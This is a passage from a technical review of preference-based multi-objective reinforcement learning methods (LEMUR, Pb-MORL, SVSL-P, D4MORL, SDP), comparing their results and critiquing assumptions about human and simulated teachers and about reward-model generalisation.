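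This set covers only compromises between the teachers. If one teacher's profile puts 0.6 on speed and the other's puts 0.4, any weighting of the two gives speed a weight between 0.4 and 0.6. For the delivery robot, policy C is at least as good as any other throughout that range, so the two teachers could share it. Adikari and colleagues used these profiles for two of their four tasks and describe the teachers as conflicting. On one of those two tasks, they also tried profiles as far apart as 0.9 and 0.1. LEMUR still achieved more than 90 per cent of the return of an agent trained on the teachers' true utilities, with a random policy's return counted as zero.

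### LEMUR against Pb-MORL

The four tasks were landing a spacecraft, controlling a hopping robot, controlling a running robot called a cheetah, and closing a drawer with a robot arm. Scripted teachers answered all the questions. The table gives hypervolume, with standard deviations over five seeds.

| Task | Unit | LEMUR | Pb-MORL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MO-LunarLander | ten thousand | 1.10 ± 0.03 | 1.09 ± 0.06 |
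| MO-Hopper | million | 3.67 ± 0.28 | 2.27 ± 0.03 |
| MO-Cheetah | million | 48.6 ± 1.3 | 49.0 ± 1.2 |
| MO-MetaWorld (drawer) | million | 2.40 ± 0.97 | 3.03 ± 2.25 |

LEMUR's hypervolume is clearly higher than Pb-MORL's only on MO-Hopper. On the other three tasks it is within one standard deviation of Pb-MORL's, and on two of them LEMUR's average is lower. On MO-Cheetah, however, the methods differ in a way that hypervolume does not show. When Adikari and colleagues measured the best compromise in each set, giving two-thirds of the weight to whichever teacher was worse off, LEMUR scored 4,886 and Pb-MORL 3,313.

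This comparison uses an adapted version of Pb-MORL, because the original cannot handle several teachers. The researchers pooled the teachers' answers to train one reward model. On the three tasks with continuous actions, where envelope Q-learning does not work, they also gave Pb-MORL the same policy-learning algorithm as LEMUR.

They attribute Pb-MORL's weaker results to the pooling, which they say forces one model to average over conflicting answers. Their labelling rule makes this unlikely. A scripted teacher's answer depends only on the two segments and the weights stated in the question, so two teachers who receive the same question give the same answer. Pooling should help, because it combines answers from a wider range of weights. Pb-MORL's reward model did fit badly on MO-Hopper, where its rank correlation with the true rewards was 0.51, compared with 0.95 for LEMUR's models. On MO-Cheetah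 the figures were 0.70 and 0.71. The cause of the gap on MO-Hopper remains unclear.

### Noise, budgets and doing without the weights

Further tests on MO-Cheetah varied one part of the method at a time. When the researchers flipped up to 15 per cent of the answers at random, LEMUR's returns held up reasonably well, while Pb-MORL's deteriorated. LEMUR normally received 3,900 answers from each teacher in this task. More answers led to faster learning and better policies, but 260 per teacher, less than a tenth of a single Pb-MORL round, were enough for adequate results.

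With 300 answers per teacher, segments of 50 steps eventually led to better policies than segments of 35 steps or a single step. Asking about the pairs on which the reward model was least certain helped only slightly. Removing the shared buffer reduced performance the most, and removing relabelling reduced it modestly.

Adikari and colleagues also replaced the weight-conditioned reward models with ones that predicted a single score for each teacher without using a weight vector, and LEMUR still learned good compromises. Including the weights raised returns and reduced the variation between runs, perhaps because the additional constraints regularise the model, though the researchers do not claim to have shown this. Stated weights are therefore optional in LEMUR, whereas Pb-MORL needs them to separate the objectives.

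Returns were similar whether the weights over the teachers were adapted during training, kept fixed or redrawn at every update. This contrasts with MAESTRO's results, but the teachers' profiles were so close together that even poorly chosen weights could miss little of the Pareto front.

Merging trained policies, as Rewarded Soups does with language models, worked badly. The researchers trained one policy for each teacher from the same random starting point, then took weighted averages of the policies' parameters. An equal mixture had a return of 820 for the first teacher, while mixtures with four-fifths of either policy had returns between 2,300 and 2,500. Rewarded Soups starts from a pretrained model, which makes it more likely that the averaged parameters will also work.

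### Two authors as teachers

To try LEMUR with real feedback, two of the authors acted as teachers for MO-Cheetah. One had written instructions to prefer fast forward movement, and the other to prefer calm movement with little effort. They watched pairs of 50-step video clips side by side and chose the better one, marked the two as equal or skipped the pair. Each gave 200 answers over eight sessions, with further training between sessions. They saw neither the true rewards nor the reward models' predictions.

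A policy trained only on the first teacher's answers ran with long, bounding strides, while one trained only on the second teacher's answers moved in a low crouch and covered less ground. LEMUR trained on both sets of answers and, according to the researchers, produced a policy that balanced the two styles. They judged this by looking at the movement and reported no measure of how satisfied either teacher was.

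The trial shows that 200 human answers can noticeably change how a simulated robot moves. But both teachers knew the method, and the clear-cut instructions made their choices easier. The protocol also contains no numerical weights, so the trial did not test whether a person can answer under a stated weight vector.

### Judging as if speed counted 70 per cent

No experiment in either paper tests whether people can make comparisons under a stated weight. Adikari and colleagues defend stated weights as standard in earlier work. They also argue that stated weights require a weaker assumption than any scripted teacher does, since a scripted teacher's utility is a known function of the true rewards. This defence is reasonable for a simulation, but it gives no reason to think that a person could make such comparisons.

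The meaning of a weight depends on the units of the scores, but these methods are intended for cases where nobody has defined the scores. Two people told to count speed as 70 per cent could have different scales in mind and honestly give opposite answers. Even a single teacher would have to invent a scale and apply it consistently across thousands of questions.

People might also simplify the task by choosing the faster trip whenever speed has the larger weight and the safer trip otherwise. Their preference would then switch at a weight of 0.5 for every pair in which one trip is faster and the other safer, although the correct switching point for A and C is 0.6. Their answers would contain no information about the real exchange rate between speed and safety, and a reward model trained on them would learn that every gain in speed equals the loss in safety.

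Other errors would be impossible to detect from the answers. Suppose a teacher moves every stated weight halfway towards 0.5, treating 0.7 as 0.6 and 1 as 0.75. When the stated weight on speed is w, the teacher is really using

(0.25 + 0.5w) r₁ + (0.75 − 0.5w) r₂ = w (0.75r₁ + 0.25r₂) + (1 − w) (0.25r₁ + 0.75r₂)

The right-hand side is an ordinary weighted sum at w, but of two blended objectives. A reward model would therefore fit every answer perfectly if its "speed" output were three-quarters speed and one-quarter safety, and its "safety" output were the reverse. A user who later set the weight on speed to 0.65 should get A, but would get C, which is best at 0.575. The errors would cancel only if the user misunderstood the weights in the same way as the teacher. LEMUR's noise test flips answers at random, so it does not cover this case.

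The closest evidence on human teachers comes from *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether people can learn to compare path segments by a given rule. Participants first learned a simple delivery game with explicit points, such as −1 for each move and +50 for reaching the goal. One rule was to add up the points in each segment, as the scripted teachers in Pb-MORL and LEMUR do. The other was regret, which measures how far the moves in a segment fall short of the best possible ones.

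After training, groups of ten people followed either rule more closely than an untrained group did. When other participants trained in one game and then compared paths in another, only the points rule carried over. Changing only the wording of the question had small effects. People can therefore learn to apply a numerical rule, at least in a simple game. But these participants knew how many points everything was worth, and their rule never changed. A Pb-MORL teacher would have to apply ten different weightings to each pair without any points to add up.

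People do not seem to add up rewards unless they are trained to. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that regret predicts real comparisons better than summed rewards do. If the delivery robot drives equally fast and equally safely in two clips, but towards the customer in the first and away in the second, the totals are equal, yet most people would prefer the first clip. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole trajectories because, it notes, simulated answers based on summed rewards over short segments do not match human judgements. Pb-MORL and LEMUR both rely on such simulated answers, so their results may overstate how well they would work with people, even if the weights never changed.

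Asking about one objective at a time would make the teacher's job easier. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let annotators name criteria such as speed or carefulness and compare two robot videos on each. In a toast-serving task, 295 pairs of videos produced 1,477 judgements. Collection was about 50 per cent faster per judgement than asking which video was better overall, because annotators could answer several questions after one viewing. However, members of the research team collected these judgements. *MAPL* (2026) similarly uses a language model to compare the movements of a four-legged robot, with a separate prompt for each objective.

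However, such answers do not determine the exchange rate between speed and safety. If a teacher reports only that A is faster and C is safer, the preference between them could switch at any weight between 0 and 1. Multiplying the learned speed scores by ten would fit the answers equally well, but a user who set the weight to 0.7 would then get a different policy. Someone still has to say which trip is better overall to settle the exchange rate.

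## SVSL-P: a dataset built from near-optimal and random behaviour

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) introduces an algorithm called SVSL-P, where SVSL stands for "social value system learning". People say which behaviour is better on each objective and which they think is better overall, so nobody has to judge under someone else's weights. From these judgements, SVSL-P learns a reward vector, plus a weight vector and a policy for each group of like-minded people.

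The objectives in this work are human values such as safety and comfort. The algorithm assumes that people broadly agree on what each value means but differ in how much it matters to them. It therefore uses one reward vector for everyone, whereas LEMUR trains a separate reward model for each teacher.

### Two simulated societies

The experiments use simulated people in two environments. In the first, firefighters in a burning building balance professionalism, which means following best practice, against proximity, which means saving lives at all costs. This environment has 400 states and five actions. Evacuating someone scores 1 for proximity, but its professionalism score falls as the fire gets worse. Pointless actions, such as evacuating an empty building, score −1 on both values, as does any step that leaves the firefighter incapacitated. An efficient episode takes about 10 steps, and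 no episode runs longer than 50.

In the second environment, a car crosses a grid of roads. Its three values are achievement (reaching the destination), safety (respecting pedestrians) and comfort (avoiding bumps).

To build the dataset, the researchers trained a policy with envelope Q-learning on the true rewards. They ran it with 50 equally spaced weight vectors and kept a set of weights whose policies made up the whole front the algorithm had found. Five weight vectors were enough for the firefighters and 14 for the car. The researchers then created two or three simulated people for each vector.

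Each person has 200 trajectories, or complete episodes. In 80 per cent of them, the agent follows the policy for that person's weights but picks a random action with probability 0.1 at each step. In a ten-step firefighter episode, the agent has roughly a 40 per cent chance of never deviating from the policy, so most of this behaviour is close to optimal. In the other 20 per cent of trajectories, the agent always acts at random.

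Finally, the researchers drew random pairs from each person's trajectories. They used the true rewards to determine which trajectory was better on each value, and combined those rewards using the person's weights to determine which was better overall.

| | Firefighters | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Weight vectors | 5 | 14 |
| People per weight vector | 3 | 2 |
| People in total | 15 | 28 |
| Near-optimal trajectories | 2,400 | 4,480 |
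| Random trajectories | 600 | 1,120 |
| Overall comparisons | 3,000 | 5,600 |
| Comparisons on a single value | 6,000 | 16,800 |

Half of each person's comparisons went into the training set and half into the test set.

With this mix, about 64 per cent of pairs contain two near-optimal trajectories, 32 per cent one near-optimal and one random, and 4 per cent two random. All of a person's near-optimal trajectories come from their own policy, so nobody compares the behaviour that suits them best with the behaviour that suits another group. In the delivery example, someone with a weight of 0.7 on speed would compare slightly imperfect versions of A with each other and with random trips, but not with C, even though a choice between A and C would reveal much more about their weights.

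### Learning the rewards and the groups

SVSL-P has one neural network for each value, which scores every state and action. Each group l also has a parameter ωᵢ for each value i, and a softmax function turns these parameters into weights:

wᵢ = exp(ωᵢ) / ( exp(ω₁) + exp(ω₂) + … )

The softmax keeps the weights positive and makes them sum to 1 while gradient descent adjusts the parameters. For example, parameters of (1, 0) give weights of (0.73, 0.27). As in Pb-MORL, the weighted sums of the learned rewards go into the Bradley–Terry model.

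Each person's group is unknown at the start, so the algorithm uses expectation–maximisation, which alternates between two steps. The first step assigns each person to the group whose weights best reproduce their overall answers. Suppose one group has a weight of 0.7 on speed and the other has 0.3, and someone prefers A to C and C to B. The first group's weights give A, C and B scores of 7, 6 and 3, which match both answers. The second group's weights give them scores of 3, 6 and 7, which match neither, so the algorithm assigns the person to the first group.

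The second step holds the groups' membership fixed and adjusts the reward networks and the weights to reduce the loss

L = L_overall − L_separation + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + …

L_overall is the cross-entropy loss on people's overall answers, using their group's weights. L_separation measures how much the groups' predictions differ, so subtracting it discourages duplicate groups. L₁, L₂ and so on are the losses on the single-value answers. Each has a multiplier λ that rises when the rewards for that value become less accurate than they have been, so learning what the values mean takes priority over learning the weights.

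Expectation–maximisation can converge to a poor grouping, so SVSL-P begins with a search on the fixed dataset. It keeps several candidate solutions, sometimes adds or removes a group at random, and refines the result. Once the rewards and groups reproduce 85 per cent of the answers, it starts training a policy with envelope Q-learning and collecting new comparisons of that policy's behaviour. In the firefighter task, 11 people compare 300 pairs of trajectories every 500 steps. SVSL-P then updates the rewards, weights and groups, and relabels the replay buffer, as Pb-MORL does.

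The learned weights depend on the scale of the learned rewards, so the algorithm can predict a person's choices without recovering the weights that the researchers assigned to that person.

### Measuring agreement with people

Three measures describe how well the learned rewards and groups fit the held-out comparisons:

- Representativeness is the share of a person's overall judgements that their group's weights reproduce, averaged over everyone.
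- Coherence is the equivalent share for judgements about a single value, such as which trajectory is more professional.
- Conciseness is the share of pairs on which the two most similar groups disagree. A low figure suggests that some groups are redundant.

SVSL-P looks for a grouping that minimises (1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness), which gives more weight to representing people well. It considers both measures because a single group, though simple, might represent many people badly, and separate groups for each person would summarise nothing despite representing everyone well.

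Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues compared SVSL-P with Pb-MORL and with SVSL, a version without fresh comparisons. SVSL learns rewards and groups from the fixed dataset, then trains a policy on those rewards with envelope Q-learning. Because Pb-MORL has no groups, they gave it evenly spaced weight vectors, assigned each person to the best-matching one, and dropped any left unused. The table gives averages over ten runs in the firefighter environment. Coherence is also averaged over the two values.

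| Method | Groups found | Representativeness | Coherence | Conciseness | Hypervolume, all candidate weights | Hypervolume, groups' weights | Maximal utility loss, groups' weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | – | – | – | – | 40.5 | 40.5 | 0 |
| SVSL | 2 | 91.5% | 85.9% | 16.3% | 0 | 0 | 46.7 |
| Pb-MORL | 2 to 4 | 92.2% | 89.2% | 6.7% | 35.4 | 31.4 | 1.2 |
| SVSL-P | 4 or 5 | 96.8% | 95.9% | 4.9% | 39.0 | 38.8 | 0.2 |

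SVSL-P reached 96 per cent of the hypervolume that envelope Q-learning achieved with the true rewards, and it usually found four of the five groups. On average, fewer than half of its groups' policies were exactly on the true front, but they were close to it, judging by the maximal utility loss. In some runs, two groups with different weights led to the same policy.

### Good rankings, useless policies

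On the test set, the SVSL and Pb-MORL reward models reproduced almost the same share of people's overall judgements, 91.5 and 92.2 per cent, so their accuracy gave little basis for choosing between them. Yet Pb-MORL's policies had a hypervolume of 35, while SVSL's had zero in every run.

The reference point for hypervolume was (0, 0), so none of SVSL's policies scored above zero on both values. The best attainable weighted scores lie between roughly 5 and 7.5, so a utility loss of 46.7 means a total score of about −40. A step lowers the score by at most 1 and an episode has at most 50 steps, so the firefighters must have spent most of a typical episode either taking pointless actions or incapacitated.

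The researchers attribute this to the learned rewards failing to generalise to the environment's dynamics. A reward model can rank the trajectories in a dataset well and still give a high score to a terrible trajectory outside it. For example, the true reward might be +0.5 for each useful action and −1 for each pointless one, while the reward model gives pointless actions +0.2.

| Trajectory | True score | Learned score |
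|---|---|---|
| Ten useful actions | 5 | 5 |
| Five useful and ten pointless actions | −7.5 | 4.5 |
| Fifty pointless actions | −50 | 10 |

The first two rows resemble a near-optimal trajectory and a random one, and the reward model ranks them correctly. It would misjudge some closer pairs, such as a perfect episode against one with a single pointless action, but those mistakes look minor. If nothing in the dataset resembles the third row, the serious error will not show up on the test set. It will show up when the firefighter is trained, because the algorithm searches for the highest-scoring behaviour, which is to never finish the job. The paper does not say which errors SVSL's rewards contained, so this example shows only one way such a failure can happen.

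Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found the same pattern in three single-objective simulated robot tasks. They trained each reward model on 52,326 comparisons, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
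|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the worse policy a higher score than the better one, so the policy-learning algorithm was not at fault. In most of the feeding data, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour movement in that direction rather than closeness to the mouth, and the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. Some other reward models in the study were more than 99 per cent accurate and still led to poor policies.

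A theorem in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) expresses the problem as a bound. It covers policies trained with a KL penalty of strength β, like the language models discussed earlier:

regret ≤ C · Var(error) / 2β

Regret here is the loss, on the true penalised objective, from optimising the learned reward instead of the true one. Var(error) is the variance of the reward model's error over the behaviour in the dataset. C is the largest factor by which optimisation can make any behaviour more common than it was in the dataset, whether the policy optimises the learned reward, the true reward or a blend of the two. If one trajectory in a thousand in the dataset shows a behaviour and the trained policy always produces it, C is at least 1,000. When C is that large, a small average error guarantees very little. The bound does not apply directly to the firefighter policies because they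 had no KL penalty to keep them near familiar behaviour, but this gave them even more freedom to move away from the data.

Ranking accuracy also treats every mistake as equally serious. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied policy-gradient training, the usual way to apply reinforcement learning to language models. They proved that errors on responses the model is very unlikely to produce have little effect, and that underrating a mediocre response can help, because the model might otherwise keep producing it. Adjusting ranking accuracy for the harm each mistake does usually made it a better predictor of the trained model's performance, but the correlation could still be weak.

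In the firefighter task, the agent may exploit even a rare behaviour if the reward model overrates it. The agent chooses half of its actions at random at the start of training, so it has many chances to find such behaviour.

### What fresh comparisons add

New comparisons can correct such errors as they arise. If the learned reward favours pointless actions, the policy starts to take them, they appear in the next round of comparisons, and people reject them.

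SVSL-P chooses these questions using a method from Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Earlier methods often picked the pairs on which the reward model was most uncertain. When Hu and colleagues tested uncertainty-based and random selection with PEBBLE in a simple navigation task, both often selected behaviour that the current policy no longer produced. Asking only about recent behaviour led to better policies, even though the learned reward could be less accurate for other behaviour. In simulated walking tasks, drawing 20 or 50 per cent of the questions from the agent's whole history worsened performance.

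Fresh comparisons in SVSL-P may also help it find the groups. The agent acts under the weights of every group, so people judge behaviour that suits other groups as well as behaviour that suits their own. The fixed dataset lacks such comparisons, which could be one reason SVSL found only two of the five firefighter groups.

However, the experiment does not separate the effect of fresher comparisons from the effect of having more of them. SVSL had 100 training pairs per person. With the settings in the supplement, SVSL-P would need judgements on about 88,000 more pairs per person in the firefighter task. A fairer test would give SVSL an equally large fixed dataset. Tien and colleagues' results suggest that a larger dataset alone might not be enough, and Hu and colleagues' results suggest that freshness matters, but neither study used this algorithm or these environments.

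Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe their feedback as less demanding than Pb-MORL's, because people answer only about their own priorities and their understanding of each value. Each question is easier, but SVSL-P needs more of them. The firefighter settings imply about 4 million answers for SVSL-P and 1.5 million for Pb-MORL. At the pace of LEMUR's human trial, one person would need about 220 hours to judge 88,000 pairs, even at one answer per pair. The researchers acknowledge that real applications would need far fewer questions.

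### Mixed results for the car

The car environment is harder, with three values and 14 weight vectors. Hypervolumes are in units of 100,000.

| Method | Groups found | Representativeness | Coherence | Conciseness | Hypervolume, all candidate weights | Hypervolume, groups' weights | Maximal utility loss, groups' weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | – | – | – | – | 1.23 | 1.23 | 0 |
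| SVSL | 1 to 5 | 77.1% | 69.5% | 5.1% | 0.56 | 0.48 | 18.6 |
| Pb-MORL | 5 to 9 | 89.0% | 76.1% | 3.1% | 1.22 | 1.19 | 1.8 |
| SVSL-P | 4 to 6 | 90.8% | 83.9% | 4.4% | 1.20 | 1.18 | 1.5 |

SVSL again did worst, but its hypervolume varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation almost as large as the average. Its representativeness was also low here, so its poor performance was partly predictable from the test set.

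SVSL-P learned the values more accurately than Pb-MORL, especially safety, where its coherence was 88 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for Pb-MORL. This is unsurprising, since only SVSL-P is trained on preferences about each individual value. But the more accurate rewards did not lead to clearly better policies. Pb-MORL had a slightly higher hypervolume, and SVSL-P's advantage in utility loss was smaller than the variation between runs.

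SVSL-P reproduced about 91 per cent of overall judgements with four to six groups, although the simulated people had 14 different weight vectors. People with different weights can rank most trajectories in the same order, so the number of groups the algorithm finds depends partly on which trajectories people compare.

In both environments, the same true reward vector generates every simulated person's answers about the individual values. The simulated people therefore agree perfectly about what safety or professionalism means, and the experiments do not test how the method performs when they disagree.

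### Groups of real train passengers

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) applied an earlier version of the grouping method to real choices, using a Swiss dataset in which 388 people each made nine choices between two train routes. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains.

The learned weights reproduced 80.7 per cent of the choices with everyone in one group and 84.5 per cent with three groups. About 262 people were in a group that put nearly all the weight on comfort, 88 were in one that mainly valued time, and 38 were in one that mainly valued cost. Business travellers made up 23 per cent of the time group but only 9 per cent of the whole sample. The algorithm had no information about why anyone was travelling, so this is some evidence that the groups reflect real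 differences.

The weight on comfort is harder to interpret because the researchers did not ask passengers which route was more comfortable. They labelled a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. In the 28 per cent of cases where these two features did not favour the same route, the comfort network could learn any score that helped predict people's choices. The researchers suspect this is why almost all the weight went to comfort when there was only one group. The "comfort" score may therefore include some of people's concern for time and cost. The researchers also trained no policies, so they did not test whether the learned rewards would hold up under optimisation.

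### Why include random behaviour?

Another way to learn people's weights is to watch what they do and infer the rewards that would explain it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prefer to learn from comparisons because rewards learned from demonstrations may only distinguish the best behaviour from everything else.

For example, a person with a weight of 0.7 on speed would demonstrate policy A. The demonstration shows that A is their favourite, but not that they prefer C to D and D to B. If a road closure ruled out A, a reward model trained only on the demonstration might choose badly among the rest. Comparisons that include poor behaviour can teach the model to rank the alternatives.

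This is a reasonable argument for including some random trajectories, but it does not establish how many. According to the paper, the proportion of random trajectories and the amount of noise in the others vary between environments, yet both environments use 20 per cent random trajectories and a noise setting of 0.1. Neither the paper nor its supplement tests any other mix, so the results do not show whether the random trajectories helped, or whether a different share would have saved SVSL's firefighters.

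## What good and poor behaviour each add to a dataset

The delivery robot's policies can help explain what SVSL-P might gain from mixing near-optimal and random trajectories. Policy A scores 10 on speed and 0 on safety, C scores 6 on both, and D scores 4 on both. A and C are each best under some weights, and C beats D on both objectives.

If w is the judge's weight on speed, A's weighted score exceeds C's by 10w − 6, and C's exceeds D's by 2. The Bradley–Terry model then gives

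P(A preferred to C) = σ(10w − 6)

P(C preferred to D) = σ(2)

| Judge's weight on speed | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of preferring A to C | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Chance of preferring C to D | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

A judge who usually picks A over C probably has a weight above 0.6. A hundred answers comparing A and C from a judge with w = 0.7 would give an estimate of w with a standard error of about 0.02. At w = 0.9 the error would be about 0.05, because nearly every answer would be the same. Answers comparing C and D would not narrow down w, however many there were.

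This calculation assumes that we already know the scores, but a reward model has to learn them. If a dataset contains only A and C, the model could give D a score of (9, 9), and a policy trained on that reward would imitate D under most weights. Comparing C with D corrects the error. Pairs like C and D are most useful early in training, or whenever the policy might produce behaviour that nobody has judged. Once the model gives poor behaviour low scores and still has to learn what the judge values, pairs like A and C are most useful.

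Poor behaviour, such as D, can also reveal information about the weights. A scores higher than D only when w is above 0.4, so comparing the two tests whether w is above that value. Comparing C with D reveals nothing about the weights because C is better on both objectives.

Dominated options like D also help indirectly, by showing how consistent a judge is. Suppose we multiply each score gap by a consistency parameter β, as in the extended Bradley–Terry model. A judge who picks A over C 73 per cent of the time could have w = 0.7 and β = 1, or w = 0.8 and β = 0.5. Comparing C with D tells these cases apart, because the judge would pick C 88 per cent of the time in the first case and only 73 per cent in the second.

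### D4MORL: expert and amateur trajectories

*Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making Via Offline Multi-Objective RL* (Zhu, Dang and Grover, 2023) introduced D4MORL, a dataset of 1.8 million trajectories from six simulated robot tasks. Five tasks have two objectives, such as speed and energy saving, and one has three. The dataset is for offline learning, in which an algorithm trains a policy from stored data without interacting with the environment.

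For each trajectory, the researchers drew a weight vector and picked the policy that matched it most closely from a set trained in advance. In the expert data, the robot follows this policy exactly. For the amateur data, the researchers multiplied the policy's action by a random factor between 0.35 and 1.65 on 65 per cent of steps. The swimming robot also takes a random action on the other 35 per cent, because scaling alone did not make its behaviour poor enough.

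Each D4MORL record contains a weight vector and the state, action and reward vector at every step, but no human or simulated comparisons. Researchers can therefore use it to test how well policies learn from good and noisy behaviour when the rewards are known, but not how well a reward model learns from judgements. They could create comparisons by adding up the rewards under chosen weights. Two expert trajectories for different weights would often resemble A and C, and an expert and an amateur trajectory for the same weights would often resemble C and D.

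The recorded weights are only approximate labels, because Zhu and colleagues matched weights to policies by each objective's share of the total return. For policy E, at (8.5, 1.5), 85 per cent of the return comes from speed, so E would be the closest match for a speed weight of 0.7, even though policy A scores higher under that weight (7 against 6.4).

Two of the methods that Zhu and colleagues tested, MODT(P) and MORvS(P), learn to predict the action from the weights, the state and a target return for each objective. After training, the user supplies the weights and the method sets a high target. *MODULI* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) instead used a diffusion model, which generates a sequence of future states and then works out the action needed to reach the next one. The table gives hypervolume as a percentage of what the expert policies achieved.

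| Task | Amateur behaviour itself | MODT(P), amateur data | MORvS(P), amateur data | MODULI, amateur data | MODULI, expert data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 89 | 94 | 96 | 96 | 101 |
| Cheetah | 98 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Hopper | 94 | 87 | 84 | 96 | 100 |
| Swimmer | 65 | 51 | 86 | 98 | 100 |
| Walker | 96 | 60 | 96 | 97 | 100 |
| Hopper, three objectives | 83 | 28 | 74 | 89 | 96 |

MODULI outperformed the amateur behaviour it learned from in every task, and came within 7 per cent of its own results with expert data. The type of noise probably helps, because the random factor averages 1, so a network that predicts the average action comes close to what the expert would have done. Amateur data is therefore mostly skilled behaviour with noise added, and these results are weak evidence of how well a method would learn from an agent that acts at random throughout. How much the noise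 harms results also depends heavily on the method, as MODT(P)'s results show.

On the cheetah task, the range of weights in the data mattered far more than the noise. Switching from expert to amateur data lowered MORvS(P)'s hypervolume only from 5.78 to 5.77 million. When Zhu and colleagues drew the weights only from the middle of the range, roughly between one-third and two-thirds, hypervolume fell to 4.80 million.

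### Good behaviour for someone else's weights

With several objectives, a trajectory that is optimal for one person can be a bad example for another. For a judge with w = 0.3, the best policy for someone in a hurry (A) scores 3, which is lower than the 4 scored by a policy that nobody should choose (D).

In *Policy-regularized Offline Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Lin, Yu and colleagues found this problem in D4MORL. They started with a method that maximises estimated reward while staying close to the actions in the data. They trained one policy for each of two opposite weight vectors, using the ant's amateur data and the hopper's expert data. With all the trajectories included, the two policies had very similar returns, and both did worse than the behaviour they had learned from. Performance improved as the researchers removed trajectories whose weights were far from the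 target. Imitation caused the damage, so it would not necessarily affect a reward model, which can learn from A's trips without copying them.

Removing data can also do harm, because what remains may cover too few situations. FP2, the method in *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), first trains on trajectories of all qualities. It then continues on the best two layers, which are the trajectories that no other dominates and those that only the first layer dominates. Non-dominated trajectories are scarce, with between 52 and 1,925 per task in the amateur sets and between 102 and 8,945 in the expert sets.

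The researchers tested FP2 on 12 versions of the expert data, each with 30 per cent of the trajectories removed to leave gaps in the range of weights. The second stage raised hypervolume in 11 of them, by up to 12 per cent. Training on only the best trajectories did worse than using both stages. This is direct evidence that mediocre and excellent behaviour can each contribute in tasks with several objectives, although FP2 imitates trajectories with known rewards rather than learning from comparisons.

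### Giving random behaviour a low reward

If everyone agrees that a behaviour is poor, there may be no need to ask about it. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, developed this idea for tasks with a single objective. Their method, sub-optimal data pre-training (SDP), has two phases before any person answers a question:

1. A random policy generates 50,000 steps of behaviour. The algorithm labels every step with the lowest reward the environment can give, and trains the reward model to predict these labels.
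2. The same steps go into the agent's replay buffer, and the agent trains briefly. This changes its behaviour, so the first questions are not about the random behaviour that the algorithm has already labelled.

Ordinary learning from comparisons then begins. Some labels will be wrong because even a random policy occasionally does something useful. Muslimani and Taylor found that the resulting bias was small.

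SDP was tested with PEBBLE and three other comparison-based algorithms on nine simulated robot tasks, using a scripted teacher. It significantly improved learning speed or final performance in 23 of the 36 combinations of algorithm and task, and made no significant difference in the rest. In three further tests, the data came from partly trained policies for a related task, such as standing when the goal was walking, and SDP worked about as well. In a version where the teacher rated single clips on a walking task, both phases were necessary for the full benefit, and 5,000 steps of poor behaviour helped less than 15,000 or 50,000.

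Muslimani and Taylor also ran a study with 16 people, some of whom did both tasks. Seven taught a simulated pendulum to swing upright, with a budget of 40 comparisons, and twelve taught a cart to swing up a pole, with a budget of 48. Each person trained one agent with SDP and PEBBLE and another with PEBBLE alone. Adding SDP significantly improved learning speed or final performance on both tasks. On the cart task, it worked about as well with people as with the scripted teacher. The researchers found no significant differences by age, gender or education, but such differences could easily go undetected in a group this small. Twelve of the 16 participants had a background in AI or machine learning.

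Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 studies of learning from comparisons and found that fewer than half tested their algorithm on people other than the authors.

Extending SDP to several objectives would not be straightforward, because behaviour that is useless overall can be excellent on one objective. In D4MORL's cheetah task, a robot that stays still gets the highest possible energy score at every step. If it were labelled with the minimum on both objectives, the reward model would learn to give resting a low energy score. In the delivery example, D scores 4 on each objective. If the same rule led the model to give D (0, 0), the model would rank A above D for a judge with w = 0.3, who prefers D. It would be safer to give low labels only on objectives where the behaviour is known to be poor.

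### Weak responses that improve a stronger model

SDP uses poor behaviour to teach a reward model what to avoid. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) asked whether a language model can also improve when both responses in every pair are weak. They hypothesised that the difference in quality between the two can be enough, even if the better response is no better than what the model already writes.

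Geng and colleagues began with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on example responses but not on comparisons. The developers of Tülu 3 had built its comparison data from the responses of much larger models, with GPT-4o as the judge. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took every preferred response from one small model and every rejected response from an even smaller one. Instead of using a judge, they assumed that the response from the larger of the two models was better. GPT-4o's judgements matched this assumption for 80.5 per cent of the pairs in their best dataset. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and averaged its scores on 11 benchmarks.

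| Source of preferred and rejected responses | Average score of the model writing the preferred responses | Average score after training |
|---|---|---|
| No comparisons | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
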